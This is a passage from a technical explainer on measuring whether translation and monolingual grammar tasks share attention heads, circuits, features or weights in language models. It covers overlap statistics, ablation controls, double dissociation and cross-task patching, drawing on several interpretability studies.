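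In symbols, the Jaccard index of two lists *A* and *B* is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the lists are equally long, the fraction of each list that also appears on the other is

$$f = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

For the language heads and equivalence heads of Lasnier and colleagues, *J* is 0.13 and *f* is 0.23.

In a model with 1,000 heads, two random lists of 50 heads share 2.5 on average, because each head on the first list has a 5% chance of being on the second. Together the lists contain 97.5 different heads, so the index is 2.5 / 97.5, or about 0.026. For random lists that each contain a fraction *p* of the heads, the expected index is approximately *p* / (2 − *p*).

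An index of 0.13 is five times the chance value and corresponds to 11 or 12 shared heads in this example. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that two random lists of *n* heads, from a model with *N*, share exactly *k*:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{n}{k}\binom{N-n}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

With these numbers, fewer than 1 in 10,000 random pairs of lists would share 11 or more heads. So the two kinds of translation head overlap far more than unrelated lists would, even though most heads on each list are missing from the other. Both lists come from translation prompts, so the 0.13 doesn't measure overlap with monolingual tasks.

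The index also misleads when one list is much longer than the other. If translation uses 100 heads and a grammar test uses 20, and all 20 are among the 100, the index is only 0.2. A better measure here is *recall*, the share of one list that the other contains. The translation list contains 100% of the grammar list, as we would expect from the interlingua hypothesis, under which translation may need additional parts.

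### Layers and cut-offs

Important heads often crowd into a few layers, which raises the overlap that chance alone would produce. Suppose the 1,000 heads are in 25 layers of 40, and both lists take ten heads from each of the same five layers. Two random choices of ten heads from a layer of 40 share 2.5 on average, so the lists share 12.5 in total. Their expected index is 0.14, slightly above the 0.13 that looked so high before. In general, if the lists take $a_l$ and $b_l$ heads from layer *l*, and every layer has *H* heads, the expected number of shared heads is

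$$E = \sum_l \frac{a_l b_l}{H}$$

If the lists come from different layers, this baseline is zero and any shared head is notable.

For translation, the overlap expected by chance could depend heavily on which layers the heads come from. The top ten heads of Brinton and colleagues are all in layers 13 and 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. If a search on a grammar test also returned ten heads from those layers, the two lists would share about 1.6 heads by chance, compared with 0.1 if both were drawn from the whole model.

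The result also depends on how many heads the researchers keep. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) searched a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for small groups of heads that matter for three tasks: recognising ungrammatical sentences such as "Leslie isn't firing that actresses", wrong equations, and wrong answers to word problems. The search samples heads at random, so they ran it 20 times per task and ranked the heads by how often it selected them.

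With the loosest cut-off, the grammar and equation heads overlapped by about 20%. The overlap fell to about 9% with a stricter cut-off and was minimal among the most frequently selected heads. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that these tasks share many weak heads but differ in their strongest ones. For equations and word problems, the overlap at the middle cut-off was about 10%, so the choice of cut-off affects which pair of tasks seems more closely related.

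Part of the decline may come from the shorter lists, because the overlap expected by chance also falls. Two random halves of a model have an expected index of 0.33, two random quarters 0.14, and two random twentieths 0.026. The reported percentages include no such baseline. The selected heads also varied from one run to the next. If two searches for the *same* task agree on only half their heads, two searches for different tasks can't be expected to agree on more. An overlap is therefore easiest to interpret alongside a floor from random lists matched by layer and a ceiling from repeated searches on one task.

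### Two tasks that share most of their heads

The best-known positive result comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They used path patching in GPT-2 Medium to compare the task with the repeated name to one where the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them.

The tasks look different, but the model solves them in similar steps. Some heads detect a repeated word, which is a name in one task and an object in the other. Their output influences later heads, the movers, which copy the answer from the prompt. The steps differ mainly in the heads between these two groups. In the name task, *inhibition heads* make the movers attend less to the repeated name. In the colour task, *content gatherer heads* pass them information about which object the question refers to.

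Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one task, 25 were important for both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Two random lists of this length in a model with 384 heads would have an index of about 0.04. Merullo and colleagues found less overlap with two less similar tasks. The circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war shared 4 of its 18 components with the coloured-objects circuit, and the circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 with both main circuits. The researchers chose the coloured-objects task partly because its solution looked similar to the other main task's, so 78% isn't a typical figure.

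The overlap also shrank in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, the two tasks shared five of their ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output, but in GPT-2 XL they shared none. Even so, five of the name task's ten heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role in both tasks, four as movers and one as a head that suppresses what it attends to. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more routes through the network, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads for the same operation. If so, translation and monolingual tasks could work the same way in a large model without sharing any of their leading heads.

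### Overlap across many tasks

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five *formal* tasks tested whether the model gets the form of language right, for example by making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of a made-up noun. The other five tasks were *functional* and required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between components that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of all connections.

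If a model had one set of parts for grammar, the formal tasks should overlap strongly with each other and weakly with the rest.

| Pair of tasks | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 |

Even two random circuits of the largest size would have an index of only 0.015, so nearly all pairs exceed chance. But the formal tasks hardly stand out. The highest value, 0.43, was for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task.

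Hanna and colleagues also included tasks that don't involve sentences, namely sums such as "25 + 3 =" and the repetition of random tokens. These overlapped with the formal tasks by 0.09 on average, not far below the 0.15 that two grammar tests share. An overlap between translation and a grammar test would therefore be hard to interpret. Even a low value would not be evidence of specialisation, unless subject-verb agreement and plural formation are also taken to use separate components.

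A large part of the overlap comes from MLPs. Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, and most connections common to all circuits ran from one MLP to another, at every depth. When the researchers excluded this shared backbone, each circuit shrank to half its size or less, but the median index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. If every circuit had contained all the excluded connections, any two circuits would have had at least half their connections in common, and their index before the exclusion would have been at least 0.33, well above the median of 0.11. The exclusion therefore probably also covered connections between MLPs that only some tasks use.

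The choice of measure changed the picture. In a second analysis, Hanna and colleagues kept only the circuit for one task, set everything else to its value on a counterfactual prompt, and tested the model on another task. They call the share of normal performance that remains *cross-task faithfulness*,

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where *m* is the intact model's score, $m_C$ the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ the score with nothing intact. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 for the two directions between the groups. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed a cluster of their own. The division was clearer still for circuits of whole components or single neurons.

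Hanna and colleagues regard this measure as more informative than overlap, which counts vital and marginal connections equally. It would suit translation well, since researchers could keep only the translation circuit and test whether the model still prefers grammatical sentences. A medium-sized overlap would then matter less than whether the shared part helps the model perform both tasks.

### Removing the circuit for another task

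If two tasks share parts that are specific to them, removing one task's circuit should harm the other task more than removing an unrelated task's circuit. Li and Subramani tested how specific each circuit is to its task in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the repeated-name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. They scored every component on 1,000 examples per task and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

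Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task *A* after removing the circuit for task *B*. The *specificity gap* for task *A* is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the damage from removing the task's own circuit and the average damage from removing the other five. It does this for two methods of scoring components: attribution patching with the slope averaged over several points, and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The last column gives the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

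| Unit | Gap, averaged slope | Gap, relevance patching | Recurrence across examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 0.7 | 5.4 | 88.6% / 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 | 3.9% / 4.5% |

When the units were heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit reduced a model's accuracy on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit, so the circuits were not specific to their tasks. For most tasks, removing a circuit still did more harm than removing a random set of heads and MLPs of the same size and composition.

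Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. With the averaged slope, circuits for two different tasks had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56, while circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an index of only 0.23.

MLPs account for much of this overlap too. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLPs. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits found with the averaged slope. If two circuits in Gemma 2 2B each consist of 23 MLPs, they must share at least 20 of them, whatever the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the other three, all attention heads, mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which heads often do when they are contributing nothing.

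The lists of translation heads avoid this problem because they contain no MLPs, but the result still weakens the main evidence for sharing. Brinton and colleagues found that removing ten translation heads lowered GlobalMMLU margins more than removing random heads did. Removing the circuits for addition might also lower them more, although addition has little to do with translation. A stricter control would be to remove ten heads that matter for an unrelated task. If that harmed GlobalMMLU just as much, the translation heads would be important to the model in general, and the loss would give no reason to think that translation reuses components for language.

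### Double dissociation

If removing translation heads lowers BLEU by 40% and the grammar margin by 1%, the heads may be specific to translation, or the grammar margin may barely change whichever heads are removed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can also select heads using the grammar test, remove those heads instead, and measure both tasks again. If the margin now falls sharply while BLEU changes little, both measures are sensitive to head removal. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning when they compare patients with different brain injuries.

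The first four rows of the next table are the four cells of this two-by-two design, and the last row adds a third task. The results are invented, and they cover four ways a model might be organised. Each number is the percentage of its normal score that the model loses, minus the percentage it loses when the researchers remove random heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Task measured | Separate | Nested | Shared | General-purpose |
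|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation heads | Translation | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Translation heads | Grammar | 1 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Grammar heads | Translation | 2 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| Grammar heads | Grammar | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Either set | Addition | 1 | 1 | 2 | 30 |

The "separate" column shows a double dissociation. It compares two losses on the same task (40 versus 2 for translation, 35 versus 1 for grammar), so nobody has to decide how many BLEU points equal one point of grammar margin. Feucht and colleagues found this pattern for translation and copying nonsense tokens.

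In the "nested" column, translation depends on the grammar heads, but grammar doesn't depend on the translation heads. This pattern would be expected if a model translates with its ordinary language components plus a few heads that signal the task. The searches described so far are likely to favour heads that signal the task or carry the source, because their counterfactual prompts leave general grammar unchanged. Researchers who remove only those heads would see the same two results as in the "separate" column and could wrongly conclude that translation uses only its own components.

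Without the last row, the "shared" and "general-purpose" columns would be identical. A head that both tasks need may be one that all tasks need, and we can only tell by testing a task unrelated to language. Addition is a convenient choice, but several such tasks would be better, because some heads may serve every task that requires looking something up in the prompt.

When the two lists overlap, it also helps to remove three groups of heads separately: those on both lists, those only on the first, and those only on the second. Li and Subramani did this for pairs of their circuits, keeping only the components that had appeared for every example. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the part exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as its own. Addition was the exception: removing its exclusive part reduced accuracy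 by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A double dissociation is therefore possible with whole components, but a component on only one of the two lists isn't necessarily specific to that task.

These designs share the weaknesses of ablation, including the risk that other heads compensate for the ablated ones. A clear double dissociation is fairly robust against that risk, because to produce a false one, other heads would have to compensate for each set in one task but not in the other. Small losses on both tasks, whichever set is ablated, are much harder to interpret.

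### Whether a shared head does the same computation

A head that both tasks need may still do different things in each, because what it attends to depends on the vectors it receives. A head or MLP may also carry several kinds of information at once. Li and Subramani point out that networks represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so two tasks can depend on different features in the same component. The tasks then share the component but use different information from it.

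Researchers could test this by patching a head's output from a monolingual run into a translation run. Suppose a head affects verb agreement in both tasks. The model is translating "The dog is asleep" and has already written "Le chien", so the next word should be the singular "dort". The measure is the log-probability of the plural "dorment" minus that of "dort".

| Where the head's output comes from | Score for the plural |
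|---|---|
| The translation itself, without a patch | −6.0 |
| A translation with a plural subject | −2.0 |
| A French text with a singular subject | −5.5 |
| A French text with a plural subject | −2.5 |

Within translation, replacing the singular output with a plural one raises the score by 4. Replacing the output from the singular French text with that from the plural one raises it by 3. The ratio of the two,

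$$R = \frac{m(z_{\text{mono, pl}}) - m(z_{\text{mono, sg}})}{m(z_{\text{trans, pl}}) - m(z_{\text{trans, sg}})}$$

is 0.75. Here $m(z)$ is the score when the head's output is *z*. A ratio near 1 means that the later layers can use the head's monolingual output almost as well as its output in translation. A ratio near 0 would mean that the head, though important in both tasks, writes number in a different form in each, or writes it in only one. The singular French text serves as a control. It shows how much the score changes merely because the output comes from another kind of prompt, which here is only 0.5.

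Even with a ratio of 1, the head could write the same signal in both tasks but get it from different places, such as the English subject in one and the French subject in the other. To check this, researchers would have to patch what the head reads as well as what it writes. None of the translation studies described so far reports a patch between translation and monolingual runs.

The closest experiment again uses the coloured-objects task. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads from the name task were active here too, but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. So they forced the three inhibition heads and the suppressing head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

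Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the suppressing head gave 78.1%. The gain alone isn't surprising, since the intervention gave these heads information about which answers were wrong. The effect on the movers, further on in the model, is more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The movers respond to the inhibition heads in the same way in the name task. This is good evidence that the link between the two groups works the same way in both tasks, even though ablation or patching on the colour task would have suggested that the inhibition heads were useless there.

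### Features and single weights

If one head can hold several features, smaller units should separate tasks better. The neuron circuits of Li and Subramani do, with gaps of nearly 30 points, but different addition problems mostly depend on different neurons. A list of neurons for the whole task therefore covers less than 5% of what the model uses on a given example. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. A comparison of translation and grammar at this level might find little overlap simply because the neurons used vary from sentence to sentence.

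In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features in Gemma 2 2B by linking those in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together over a prompt. They looked for groups that represent a word, such as "love", or a relation, such as translation into Spanish. The test tasks were recalling facts about ten countries, translating eleven English words into three languages, and changing eight English verbs in ways such as forming the past tense or giving a synonym. The intact model did every task correctly.

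When the model was translating "love" into Spanish, removing the group for Spanish changed its most likely answer from "Amor" (41%) to the English word "Love" (42%). Removing the group for "love" made the model produce other Spanish words. Suppressing one language group and amplifying another switched the target language in 98% of cases.

The next table gives accuracy after Deng and colleagues removed the features for one task.

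| Features removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Word translation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Verb changes | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Removing translation features left the other two tasks, one of them monolingual, intact. This result is informative only if the removal also substantially harms translation, and the example with "love" shows that it can. The 0.83 for translation measures side effects on the remaining translations, because it excludes prompts that overlap with the word and language whose features the researchers had removed.

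In the other direction, removing the features for English verbs lowered translation accuracy to 0.64. Together with the row above, this resembles the nested pattern, in which translation needs monolingual components but not the reverse. But performance on country facts fell almost as much, so some of the verb features are probably general-purpose.

The method also favours specific features, because Deng and colleagues excluded all features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text. In preliminary tests, removing frequently active features made the model's output incoherent. A feature for plural nouns or for ordinary French would probably exceed the 1% limit, so the comparison leaves out the features most likely to be common to translation and other language tasks.

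Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, studied individual weights in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each model on different languages and estimated each weight's importance by multiplying it by its gradient. They found a core of weights that mattered in all the languages and other sets that mattered mainly for English, Chinese or French. They then zeroed the top 1% of each set. They mainly measured how well the model's vectors predicted brain activity in 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language.

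Removing the core weights reduced the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 60%. It also raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so that model could no longer predict text. Damage this severe fits the general-purpose column of the invented table at least as well as the shared column. Hanna and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier study that zeroed a "core linguistic region" but did not check whether language suffered more than other abilities.

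The language-specific lesions are more informative because the models kept working and the damage depended on the language. For example, removing the English weights selectively weakened the prediction of brain activity in English listeners. This supports the view that one model contains both shared and language-specific weights. For translation, this division would matter most if the French weights were needed equally for writing French from scratch and for translating into it. Weaker prediction of listeners' brain activity doesn't show that the weights are needed for either task.
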